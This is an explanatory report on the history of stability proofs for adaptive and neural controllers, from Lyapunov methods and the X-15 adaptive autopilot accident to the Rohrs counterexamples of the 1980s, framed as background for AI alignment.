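# Stability guarantees for learned controllers: what 1990s neurocontrol found and what it means for AI alignment

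## Feedback, stability and what a guarantee says

Neurocontrol is the use of neural networks as controllers, or as models inside controllers, for physical systems such as aircraft, robots and chemical plants. It grew out of adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters from data while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace adaptive control to the 1950s and find a burst of work with neural networks in the 1990s. In both fields, a controller that keeps changing while it runs a machine can make the machine unstable, so much of the literature consists of proofs that the machine and controller together will stay stable during learning.

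Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This older history is relevant to alignment because engineers put learning systems in control of machines, proved theorems about how the combined system would behave, and in some cases then saw a design with such a proof go unstable.

### A car on cruise control

The plant is the system somebody wants to control, in this case the car. The controller is the software that compares the measured speed with the speed the driver set and adjusts the throttle accordingly. The state is the set of numbers that describes the plant at a given moment. Speed is almost enough to describe the car for cruise control, but an aircraft's state also includes angles and rates of turn.

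Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe controlling a car's speed without the speedometer, which is called open-loop control. The designer works out in advance which throttle angle gives the desired speed and fixes the throttle there. This works badly because nobody knows how many passengers will get in, the road has hills, and models of engines and tyre forces are imprecise. Closed-loop control instead uses the measured error to correct the throttle, so it copes with much that the designer did not know. The car affects the controller through the speedometer, and the controller affects the car through the throttle. Engineers call this whole circuit the closed loop.

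Stability is a property of the whole loop of controller and car, so a car that is well-behaved on its own can be part of an unstable loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion to a textbook on feedback, lists among the drawbacks of feedback that it can cause instability when used badly. Suppose the controller reacts strongly to a speed reading that is a second old. It keeps opening the throttle after the car has recovered its speed, so the car overshoots. The controller then cuts the throttle for too long, and each swing can be larger than the last.

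An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop stays in if nothing disturbs it. If x is the difference between actual and desired speed, a well-designed cruise control has an equilibrium at x = 0. Stability concerns how the loop behaves near that equilibrium.

### Stable, asymptotically stable, ultimately bounded

*Nonlinear Systems and Control* (Schuster, 2024) presents the standard definition of stability as a challenge and an answer. An equilibrium is stable if, for any tolerance someone names, however small, there is a starting distance, perhaps much smaller, such that every motion that begins within that distance stays within the tolerance forever. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable in this sense because a small enough push produces a small enough swing, even though the swing never dies out.

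Asymptotic stability also requires that the state converge to the equilibrium. The hanging pendulum does this because friction damps its swing. The same pendulum has another equilibrium when balanced upright, but that one is unstable, which is why Schuster insists that stability is a property of an equilibrium and not of a system.

(Why not just ask for convergence and drop the part about staying close? Because a state can converge after a long detour. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give an example in which every motion except one that sits at the origin ends up at the same point on a circle, yet a motion that starts just past that point travels all the way round before it arrives. An aircraft that returns to level flight by way of a full roll has converged. The passengers may have a view on it.)

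Real machines seldom reach an equilibrium exactly, because disturbances keep pushing them. Schuster's example is the equation dx/dt = −x + d sin t, in which x would decay to zero without the persistent disturbance of size d. If d = 0.1 and x starts at 1, x is within 0.2 of zero after about 2.2 units of time and stays within that range, but it never comes to rest. This property, in which the error enters a bounded region and remains there, is called ultimate boundedness. It is the natural property to try to prove for a neural network, since a network of limited size usually fits the function it is meant to learn imperfectly, and the remaining approximation error acts on the loop much as a disturbance does.

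Ultimate boundedness is also easy to overrate, because a theorem that doesn't give the size of the bound may tell an engineer very little. A car's speed error is ultimately bounded if it eventually stays within 0.2 km/h, which is excellent, but also if it eventually stays within 60 km/h, which is useless.

### Checking a controller by hand

For most nonlinear systems, nobody can write down a formula that gives the future motion from the starting state. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without one. His method uses a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else nearby. If V never increases as the system moves, the equilibrium is stable and V is called a Lyapunov function. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

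Dahleh and colleagues suggest thinking of V as energy. The state is like a ball in a bowl, with V as its height. If the height never rises, the ball cannot climb out, and if it keeps falling wherever the ball is, the ball must end up at the bottom. Neither conclusion requires calculating the ball's path.

Here is a complete case. Let the plant be

dx/dt = ax + u

where u is whatever the controller does and a is a fixed number. If a is positive, the plant runs away when left alone, as a broomstick balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans. (A car is tamer: drag makes its a negative.) Let the controller push back in proportion to the deviation, u = −kx, with a fixed gain k. Then

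dx/dt = ax − kx = −(k − a)x.

Try V = x². It is zero at x = 0 and positive elsewhere. By the chain rule,

dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2(k − a)x².

If k is greater than a, the right-hand side is negative for every nonzero x, so x² always falls and x = 0 is asymptotically stable from any starting point. With a = 1, k = 3 and time in seconds, about 14% of the initial deviation is left after one second.

The engineer needed only an upper bound on a. If a is certainly below 2, then k = 3 is safe whatever the exact value of a. Without an upper bound, no fixed k is safe, and the controller has to find a suitable k from data as it runs. This is the problem studied in adaptive control.

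The same calculation works with an unknown disturbance whose size never exceeds D. In that case, x² still falls whenever x is further than D/(k − a) from zero. The deviation therefore settles to within about that distance of zero, and it gets within any slightly larger distance in finite time. With D = 0.1 and the numbers above, the distance is 0.05. Raising k reduces it, so in this model more gain is always better.

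Lyapunov's method includes no procedure for finding V. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as hard work that takes skill and experience, and reports that thousands of papers on adaptive control over three decades are in good part about constructing such functions. Failing to find a suitable V proves nothing about the system's stability. For a pendulum with friction, Schuster shows that the obvious choice, the mechanical energy, establishes only stability by the basic theorem, while a less obvious function establishes asymptotic stability.

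### What the model leaves out

The check above shows that the loop is stable for any k greater than a. A larger k also holds x closer to zero, which is a reason to choose a high value such as k = 30.

Suppose that a tenth of a second passes between the measurement of x and the moment the controller's push takes effect. The equation dx/dt = ax + u doesn't include this delay. With a = 1 and k = 3, the loop remains stable for delays of up to about 0.44 seconds. With k = 30 the limit is only about 0.05 seconds, so the machine oscillates with growing swings, even though the proof is correct for the equation without the delay.

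Delay, actuator lag and the bending of a wing are examples of unmodelled dynamics, the behaviour of the real plant that the design model leaves out. Engineers seldom know this behaviour in detail, but they can often say how large it might be. Slides from UC San Diego describe the true plant as the model plus an unknown term that stays below a stated limit at every frequency. The question is then whether the loop is stable for every plant that fits this description.

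Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell whose article began as a lecture in 1989, makes the point in terms of frequency. A physical system follows its model well up to some frequency, and above that the model is unreliable. Stein calls this limit the available bandwidth and stresses that the hardware sets it, so a better controller design cannot raise it. A person balancing a broomstick has an available bandwidth of about two cycles per second, which is enough for a long stick because it falls slowly. The task gets much harder when the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half, and it is hopeless with a very short one.

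Stability margins measure how much unmodeled behavior a closed loop can tolerate. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the loop can change before the loop goes unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra lag it can tolerate. In the example with a = 1, k = 3 and a delay of a tenth of a second, the gain can rise about fivefold or fall to a third. Too little gain cannot stabilize the plant, which is unstable by itself, and too much gain combines with the delay to cause growing oscillations. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) explains that aircraft that are unstable without their controllers behave in the same way. A typical requirement in flight control is that the loop remain stable under a doubling or halving of the gain (6 decibels) and 45 degrees of extra phase lag (an eighth of a cycle).

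These margins cannot always be achieved. The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992, was so unstable that its engineers had to ask for the usual requirements to be relaxed, as did the engineers of NASA's supersonic X-59. Stein recalled that the X-29's design teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, when a short calculation would have shown at the outset that the aircraft was marginal. The calculation uses a conservation law, under which feedback that makes a loop less sensitive to disturbances at some frequencies makes it more sensitive at others, and the increase is larger when the plant is unstable. Grauer has since found that Stein's figure for the X-29's available bandwidth disagrees with NASA's documents, though the general argument holds.

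### Where a neural network comes in

In this report, a neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers and need not resemble a brain. Adjustable internal numbers, called weights, determine which output each input produces. Training adjusts the weights using data.

The smallest possible example has one unit. Replace the controller u = −3x by u = −3 tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that follows x closely near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Near the equilibrium the two controllers are almost identical. Far from it the network's output never exceeds 3. With a = 1 and V = x² as before,

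dV/dt = 2x(x − 3 tanh x),

which is negative only while x lies between about −2.98 and 2.98, leaving out zero itself. A motion that starts at 2.9 returns to zero. One that starts at 3.1 runs away and never comes back. The set of starting points that lead back to the equilibrium is its region of attraction, and here it is an interval rather than the whole line. The same would happen with the original controller if its actuator could push no harder than 3, as every real actuator has some limit. Stein lists it as a basic fact about loops with unstable parts that they are only locally stable.

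Anybody can do this check with a pocket calculator when there is one unit and one state variable, but with thousands of weights and a dozen state variables, it requires establishing the sign of dV/dt at every point of a twelve-dimensional region.

All of this assumes that the weights are fixed. If the network keeps learning while it controls the plant, the weights change too. Vernade and colleagues note that a learning procedure can be viewed as a dynamical system whose state is the current parameter values. A proof about a learning controller then has to cover the plant's state and the weights together, because each affects the other.

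### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee discussed from here on has the same form:

*If the plant meets the listed assumptions, then the closed loop has the named property.*

In full, the hand check shows that x = 0 is asymptotically stable from every starting point if dx/dt = ax + u describes the plant at every x, a is less than k, the measurement of x is exact, and u takes effect at once and can be as large as the formula requires. Most of those conditions did not appear in the algebra. The delay violated one of them, and the limit on the actuator violated another.

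Annaswamy and Fradkov observe that all approaches to control make assumptions about what is known and what is unknown, so no choice of design method avoids them. A theorem can be correct and still fail to describe the machine. Stein opens his article with a short, correct theorem about which feedback loops are stable, then points out that the theorem applies to the Saab Gripen, a prototype of which crashed on landing in February 1989, and to the Chernobyl reactor.

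The property guaranteed needs as much scrutiny as the assumptions. If the speedometer reads 5 km/h low, the cruise control can hold the car as steadily as before, but 5 km/h faster than the driver intended. The loop is still stable in every sense defined above, even though the car may be breaking the speed limit.

Engineers can also check some of the assumptions more fully than others. They can measure an actuator's delay on a test bench and look up how far a control surface moves, but they can only estimate the largest gust an aircraft will meet in thirty years of service and what the model has left out.

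## From trial-and-error adaptation to stability proofs, 1958 to 1980

A fixed gain is safe if the engineer knows a bound on the plant. By the mid-1950s, aircraft designers were finding it hard to set useful bounds. A control surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air has almost no effect near the edge of space, so a gain that suits one altitude is badly wrong at another.

The US Air Force studied adaptive control in 1956 and soon paid for flight tests on two fighters, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). This work drew little on stability theory. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, calls these years the brave era and describes its method as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!"

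### The MIT rule

Whitaker and colleagues at MIT published the best-known of these ideas in 1958. Their controller runs next to a reference model, which is a simulated ideal response that the closed loop should imitate. Let y be the plant's output, y_m the model's output and e = y − y_m the error. If θ is an adjustable parameter of the controller, the MIT rule is

dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

where the positive number γ sets the speed of adaptation. The derivative of e²/2 with respect to θ is e ∂e/∂θ, so the rule moves θ in whichever direction reduces the squared error. This is gradient descent. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that researchers in pattern recognition were using much the same algorithm in the early 1960s.

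Take a motor whose speed is y = bu, where u is the voltage and b is positive but unknown. The speed should equal a command r, and the controller is u = θr. Then e = (bθ − 1)r and ∂e/∂θ = br. The designer doesn't know b, but it is only a positive factor here, so γ can absorb it. The rule becomes

dθ/dt = −γ e r = −γ b r² (θ − 1/b).

From any starting point θ heads for 1/b, which is exactly right, and a larger γ gets it there sooner.

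If the adjustment comes T seconds after the error, the rule is correcting the θ of T seconds ago, so it overshoots 1/b, just as the cruise control with an old speed reading overshot its target. With a constant command, θ settles only if γbr²T is less than π/2. If γ, b and r all equal 1, the delay must be under about 1.57 seconds. Doubling the command to r = 2 cuts that limit to 0.39 seconds, because r is squared. So this controller can pass every test with small commands and still go unstable with a larger one.

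Slower adaptation fixes that case, but not every case. If the command oscillates and the error signal lags it by between a quarter and three-quarters of a cycle, the rule multiplies the two and gets a product with the wrong sign on average. It then pushes θ away from 1/b, however small γ is. Annaswamy and Fradkov identify this kind of lag as the main cause of instability under the MIT rule.

### The X-15 and its adaptive autopilot

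The most ambitious adaptive controller of the period was Honeywell's MH-96 autopilot, which didn't use the MIT rule. It flew on the third of three X-15s, rocket planes that a B-52 bomber carried up and released. The other two had conventional stability systems whose gains did not adapt.

The MH-96 autopilot smoothed the pilot's commanded rotation rate with a simple reference model, compared the result with the aircraft's actual rate, and multiplied the difference by a gain. A higher gain makes the aircraft follow the model more closely, so the designers wanted the highest gain that kept the loop stable. The autopilot found this limit by raising the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability. A filter picked out signals near the frequency of that oscillation. The autopilot lowered the gain when those signals grew past a preset size and raised it otherwise.

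This worked well for a long time. The MH-96 flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain systems for flights out of the atmosphere, where its higher gain damped the aircraft's motions earlier in the descent. It also did not need accurate advance knowledge of the aerodynamics. In a simulator, it gave acceptable handling even with aerodynamic characteristics that made the aircraft impossible to fly unaided.

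But the gain changer estimated how close the loop was to instability from one filtered signal, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Electrical noise or sharp stick movements could look like oscillation, so the gain dropped unnecessarily. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide an approaching instability until a disturbance took up the slack, and large slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation. In both of these cases the gain rose too far. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll and the pitch axis was using all their available movement.

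On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 to 266,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a detailed timeline of the flight. One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The motor was an off-the-shelf part that had flown at lower altitudes without incident, so the designers assumed it would be fine higher up (NASA, 2015). During a planned wing-rocking maneuver the aircraft began to drift off its heading. A key cockpit instrument had two display modes, and Adams appears to have read it in the wrong one. Staff in the control room had no display of heading, and at 10:33:25 they told Adams that he was in "real good shape". He reported a spin thirty-six seconds later.

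According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft recovered at 118,000 feet into an inverted dive, high enough that Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds after the recovery, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

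The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread the display and possibly had vertigo. It held that the electrical disturbance had degraded the controls and added to his workload, and that the MH-96 then caused the breakup. Its two major recommendations were a heading display for the control room and vertigo screening for pilots. Aviation Week nevertheless ran the second half of the findings in its August 26, 1968 issue under the headline "X-15 Crash Spurs Adaptive Control Study".

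NASA reexamined the accident decades later. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe it as the only flight accident to have killed crew aboard an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues, who took part in that review, found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the boost or the experimental maneuvers. They put more weight on managers' failure to require environmental tests of the experiment, and on the failure of both the cockpit and the control room to alert him to the malfunctions. They thought the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it at the first signs of trouble.

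The adaptive system didn't start the accident, turn the aircraft off its heading or mislead the pilot about its heading. It probably made matters worse during the arcing, since that kind of noise was known to lower its gain, and Barshi and colleagues list the design of the gain control among the contributing factors. The system contributed most at the end of the flight. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft survived the spin but was then destroyed by loads from the limit cycle. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. NASA's engineers also attributed the loss to the autopilot in 1971, but described the mechanism a little differently. In their account, saturation in one axis took away control of the other, and the motions left over from the spin continued until the airframe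 failed.

Orr, one of the reviewers, explained the limit cycle with describing functions, an approximate method for predicting oscillations that predates modern computers. NASA reports his view that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case. The mathematics for predicting the limit cycle was available in the 1960s, although it did not provide a proof of stability.

In a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and then with a modern controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the surfaces that control pitch and roll. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, with a limit cycle in the adaptive gain. The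 simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery. With the modern controller, which had a stability proof, the aircraft recovered and completed the maneuver. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), by the same three researchers, examines the flight with a Lyapunov-based controller that also switches between gains prepared for different flight conditions and accounts for actuator limits.

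The 2008 paper goes much too far in concluding that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers. The 80% loss is an assumption, so the simulation shows that such a failure would be enough to produce most of the known events, but not that it happened. The paper's equations also limit how far a control surface can move, while the 1971 account depends on how fast it can move. Finally, a proof about the autopilot doesn't cover mistakes by the control room, which told the pilot that all was well when the aircraft was sideways to its flight path.

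### Deriving the rule from the proof

Work on stability proofs for adaptive control began before the crash, so the crash can't have prompted it. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the use of Lyapunov's method in adaptive control to Grayson in 1963, followed by Shackcloth and Butchart in 1965 and Parks in 1966. In Parks's redesign, the designer chooses a Lyapunov function first and then picks the adaptation rule that makes it decrease. Designers had usually invented the rule first and checked its stability afterward.

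The simplest case uses the plant from the cruise-control discussion,

dx/dt = ax + u

but now a is unknown and the engineer has no upper bound on it. The controller is u = −kx, and the gain k changes according to

dk/dt = gx²

with g a positive constant. The gain rises whenever x is away from zero, and rises faster the further away x is.

Choose any positive number m and let k* = a + m. This is a gain that would stabilize the plant if somebody knew a. The controller never uses k*, which appears only in the proof. The state of the combined system is the pair (x, k), and the Lyapunov function measures both the deviation x and the distance of k from k*:

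V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g).

Differentiate it, and substitute dx/dt = (a − k)x and dk/dt = gx²:

dV/dt = x · dx/dt + (k − k*)/g · dk/dt

= (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x²

= (a − k*)x²

= −mx².

The terms in k cancel, which is the reason for choosing dk/dt = gx². The unknown a also disappears, because k* contains it.

V therefore never increases, so neither x nor k can grow without limit. V also can't fall below zero, which means that the integral of mx² over all future time is at most the starting value of V. Since x and its rate of change are both bounded, x can't keep making excursions of a fixed size forever without that integral becoming infinite. So x goes to zero, for every value of a and every starting point. (Control engineers call the general form of this last step Barbalat's lemma.)

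What about k? The proof doesn't show that k approaches k*, and it couldn't, since m was arbitrary. When x = 0, dV/dt is zero for every value of k, so the gain stops wherever it happens to be. In this small example one can calculate where that is. Along any motion the quantity gx² + (k − a)² stays constant, so if x is not zero at the start, k ends at

a + √(gx₀² + (k₀ − a)²)

where x₀ and k₀ are the starting values. With a = 1, g = 1 and k₀ = 0, a start at x₀ = 1 leaves the gain at about 2.41, and a start at x₀ = 3 leaves it at about 4.16. It is the same plant both times. The controller hasn't discovered a. It has raised k until k was large enough.

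The deviation x can also grow before it shrinks to zero. If the same system starts at x₀ = 0.1, x rises to about 1.0, ten times its starting value, before the gain k is large enough to reverse the growth. The proof allows this because its bound on x depends on the unknown a. A larger g lowers the peak, to about 0.14 when g = 100. The gain k can never decrease, which matters if a disturbance keeps x away from zero, as engineers found in the 1980s.

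With a reference model, the redesigned rule looks surprisingly like the old one. Åström works through the plant dy/dt = −ay + bu, with b positive, and the controller u = θ₁r − θ₂y, where r is the command. The approximate MIT rule multiplies the error by smoothed copies of r and y. The Lyapunov design multiplies it by r and y themselves:

dθ₁/dt = −γre and dθ₂/dt = γye.

The new rule is nearly the same as the old one with the smoothing removed. It no longer approximates the gradient of the squared error, but the designer now has a proof that the error goes to zero.

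### When the parameters are learned as well

Åström uses a = 1 and b = 0.5 for this plant, with a reference model that approaches r at a rate of 2 and settles there. The controller matches the model exactly with θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2. But if the command r never changes, the plant settles at r whenever θ₁ = θ₂ + 2, so the pairs (3, 1) and (2, 0) also give zero error once it settles. Adaptation can stop at any such pair. The mistake shows up only when the command changes. With (2, 0), for example, the plant responds half as fast as it should.

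Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. The signals that multiply the parameters form a vector φ, here (r, −y). This vector is persistently exciting if there are a time T and a positive number c such that, for every unit vector w, the integral of (w·φ)² over any interval of length T is at least c. This means that no combination w·φ can stay close to zero for long. A constant command fails this condition because y settles at r, and the two components of φ then sum to zero. A sine wave satisfies it for two parameters because y lags behind r, so neither signal is a fixed multiple of the other. With more parameters, the command generally needs to contain more frequencies.

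Designers can often arrange this by choosing the command, but doing so conflicts with the purpose of control. A cruise control, for example, is meant to hold a steady speed, but it learns very little about the car while the speed is steady.

The Soviet engineer Aleksandr Feldbaum had described this conflict in 1960 under the name dual control. The best action under uncertainty has two jobs: it should steer the plant, and it should probe the plant so that later steering improves. Åström's example is a process in which the next output is y + bu plus noise, and the aim is to hold the output at zero. The controller has an estimate b̂ of the unknown b, and the variance P measures its uncertainty. If it treats the estimate as the truth, it chooses u = −y/b̂. If it minimizes the expected squared error at the next step, it chooses

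u = −b̂y/(b̂² + P).

With b̂ = 0.5 and P = 1, the first formula gives −2y and the second, called cautious control, gives −0.4y.

Caution also slows learning, which the one-step calculation leaves out. If the noise has variance σ², an action u reduces the uncertainty from P to σ²P/(σ² + u²P). With σ² = P = 1, an action of size 1 halves the uncertainty, while an action of size 0.1 reduces it by about 1%. The cautious controller takes its smallest actions when uncertainty is greatest, so the uncertainty can stay high for a long time. Feldbaum's optimal controller takes the future benefit of learning into account, so it sometimes takes a larger action than the present error justifies.

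Computing that controller is another matter. Åström and Helmersson did it in 1986 for this one-parameter problem, on a grid of 128 by 128 points, looking ahead as many as 30 steps. Each further unknown adds dimensions to the grid, and the work soon becomes impossible. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the compromise that most of adaptive control adopted: prove stability first, then worry about learning the parameters, and leave optimality until last. (Machine learning knows Feldbaum's problem as exploration against exploitation.)

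### The theorems of 1980

In the scalar proof, the controller measures the entire state. A real plant may have a dozen state variables and one sensor, so the controller has to work from filtered records of past inputs and outputs. This makes the proof much harder. The adaptation argument shows that a suitably scaled error becomes small, but the scaling depends on the size of the signals in the loop. Assuming that those signals stay bounded would be circular, because their boundedness is what has to be proved.

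Engineers used adaptive controllers before they had stability proofs. In 1973, Swedish engineers in Lund ran one on an ore crusher in Kiruna, 1,400 kilometers away, over a telephone line with a homemade modem. Åström reports that the crusher's power rose from 170 to 200 kilowatts.

In 1980, Morse, and separately Narendra, Lin and Valavani, published general stability proofs for controllers that operate in continuous time, and Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines published one for controllers that sample the plant at intervals. The proofs differ in detail, but they all show essentially that every signal in the closed loop stays bounded and that the difference between the plant's output and the desired output goes to zero, however wrong the initial parameters are. None of the proofs requires persistent excitation, because the output can be right even when the parameters are wrong.

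The plant must be linear with constant parameters, and the standard versions add four conditions:

1. The engineer knows the direction in which the plant first responds to a push. In the scalar example, if a positive u lowered x instead of raising it, each increase in k would make the runaway worse.
2. The engineer knows how directly the input acts on the output. For a sampled plant this is the number of samples before an input has any effect. For a continuous one it is the number of integrations between them, called the relative degree.
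3. The engineer knows an upper bound on the plant's order, roughly the number of state variables that link input to output.
4. Holding the output exactly where it should be does not require an input that grows forever. Many aircraft violate this for altitude: to climb, the tail pushes down first, so the aircraft sinks slightly before it rises. A controller that tries to cancel the dip exactly has to use ever larger movements of the tail.

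The basic theorems also assume that no disturbance persists and that the actuator delivers whatever the controller commands. The X-15 did not meet the second assumption during the final dive, because its control surfaces were already moving as fast as they could. The MH-96 had no stability guarantee, but even a controller with a 1980 proof would have been outside its guarantee during that dive.

Engineers can usually establish the first condition by applying an input and watching how the plant responds. The third is harder to establish. Every actuator lag adds to the plant's order, each way a wing can bend adds two state variables, and a pure time delay makes the order of a continuous plant infinite. An engineer who designs for a third-order plant therefore assumes that all the faster behavior is absent, when normally it is only small. The counterexamples of 1982 started from that difference.

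## How proven adaptive controllers became unstable, 1982 to 1990

Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at MIT, simulated the newly proven adaptive controllers on a plant with slightly more dynamics than the proofs assumed, and the controllers became unstable. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) concluded that engineers could not regard the existing algorithms as "serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published a revised version in a journal as *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

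### The simulations

The designer believes that the plant is dy/dt = −y + 2u. The reference model is dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r, where r is the command, and the controller is

u = k_r r + k_y y

with two gains to adapt. The closed loop would match the model exactly at k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1. The real plant also has a fast, well-damped part that the designer has left out. It acts roughly like two extra lags of a fifteenth of a second each, while the part the designer knows about takes about a second to respond.

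A controller with fixed gains would have a wide stability margin. The full loop stays stable until k_y reaches about −17, so the feedback could be about seventeen times stronger than needed. Flight control engineers typically require a factor of two.

In the first run the command was 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. At that frequency, about two and a half cycles per second, the closed loop's output lags its input by half a cycle. The adaptation rule multiplies the error by the signals in the loop and integrates the product to get the gains. The controller then multiplies the same signals by these gains to form u. If the error and a signal contain the same sine wave, their product has a constant part, and its integral grows steadily. The controller therefore responds increasingly strongly at that frequency, and because of the half-cycle lag, each correction pushes the output the wrong way. The simulated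 output blew up within 20 seconds, although the gains at that moment would have been safe if held fixed. With the sine wave at 8 radians per second, where the lag is smaller, the output did not blow up.

An engineer can keep a particular frequency out of the command but not out of the disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues give mains hum as an example. When they held the command at 2 and added 0.5 sin 16.1t to the output, the loop failed in the same way. With 0.5 sin 8t, the output settled into a small steady oscillation and looked fine, but k_y kept drifting away from −1 until the loop went unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. With a constant command, they found no disturbance frequency that prevented the drift. Filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which a command destabilized the loop.

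The 1982 paper reported instability with disturbances of a few millionths. Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic pointed out errors in those runs, and the 1985 runs used disturbances between 0.1 and 3. The correction matters because time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. A constant disturbance of 3 takes on the order of a thousand seconds to destabilize the loop, so one of three millionths would take tens of millions of years. Any disturbance, however small, still destabilizes the loop eventually, but the smallest ones take too long to matter in practice.

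### Parameter drift by hand

With the command at zero, the update for k_y is minus the square of the measured output. This is the one-way rule of the scalar controller, dk/dt = gx², whose gain can rise but never fall. Add a constant disturbance d to that controller's plant:

dx/dt = ax + u + d, with u = −kx.

The stability proof now fails because the same Lyapunov function gives dV/dt = −mx² + xd, which is positive whenever x lies between zero and d/m. Inside that range V can grow, and k can grow with it.

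Once k is well above a, x sits close to d/(k − a). Putting this into the update gives

dk/dt = gd²/(k − a)²

and integrating gives

k − a ≈ (3gd²t)^(1/3).

The gain grows slowly, as the cube root of time, but without limit. With a = g = d = 1, k − a is about 3.1 after 10 seconds, 6.7 after 100 and 14.4 after 1,000. The controller keeps getting better judged by its output, because the deviation x falls from 0.32 to 0.15 to 0.07 at those same times.

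Now put two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each between the controller and the plant. For a fixed k, the motions of the loop are governed by the roots of

(s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0,

which multiplies out to

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0.

A cubic with positive coefficients describes a stable loop exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here that means 0.19 × 0.8 > 0.01(k − 1), or k − 1 < 15.2. The drifting gain passes this limit after 15.2³/3 ≈ 1,170 seconds, when x has fallen to 0.066, its best value so far. The loop then begins to oscillate with a period of about 0.7 seconds, which increases x² and makes k rise even faster.

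So an engineer could watch this controller for a quarter of an hour and see only steady improvement. If the disturbance is 0.1 instead of 1, control appears good for about 32 hours. A smaller g also delays the instability but does not prevent it.

### How realistic were the examples?

The journal printed a reply by Åström directly after the 1985 paper. He gave a different diagnosis, that the constant command was not persistently exciting for two gains. Every pair of gains on the line k_r = 0.5 − k_y gives the right output. The line passes through the intended gains, k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5, and reaches the edge of instability near k_y = −17 and k_r = 17.5. A disturbance can push the gains along this line, a drift Åström had already analyzed in *Analysis of Rohrs' Counter Example to Adaptive Control* (1983). With a sufficiently large and slow sine wave in the command, only one pair of gains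 gives the right output.

If the command doesn't contain such a wave, Åström advises adding one, as dual control would, or switching the adaptation off. He says this follows the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

Rohrs and colleagues agreed that persistent excitation gives the loop some tolerance for disturbances and modeling errors, but warned that the tolerance may be extremely small. They also pointed out that the destabilizing sine wave at 16.1 radians per second counts as persistently exciting by the usual definition. The excitation has to be at frequencies where the model is good, and strong enough to outweigh the effects of signals at other frequencies.

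I think both sides were right about the mechanism, so the practical question was how often real plants met the conditions that caused instability.

 

Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) showed in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* that an adaptive controller can be robust if it samples the plant more slowly than the frequencies at which the model becomes unreliable. Most successful applications did sample slowly. According to Åström, for example, the controller for the ore crusher in Kiruna took one sample every 20 seconds. Sampling that slowly wouldn't work for an unstable aircraft, which would be out of control before the second sample.

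The 1985 paper also ends more mildly than the 1982 one. It recommends the existing algorithms only where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, which it calls "safety nets", such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues later built a safety net in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*. Their adaptive law only selects a candidate controller, and a separate layer allows or blocks its use on the plant based on that controller's recent record.

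The counterexamples also raised doubts about whether a rule with a proof is better than a rule without one. Åström compared the two kinds in 1989 on a simple task, learning a single gain that multiplies the command. If the model is perfect, the proven rule, which is derived from stability theory, is stable at every speed of adaptation, while the older MIT rule is not. Åström then added a lag of a sixteenth of a second to the plant but not to the model. With a sine-wave command at 3.9 radians per second, the MIT rule settled at a gain of 1.06, close to the correct value of 1, while the proven rule settled at 21.5. At 4.1 radians per second, the MIT rule settled at 1.07 and the proven rule had no stable solution.

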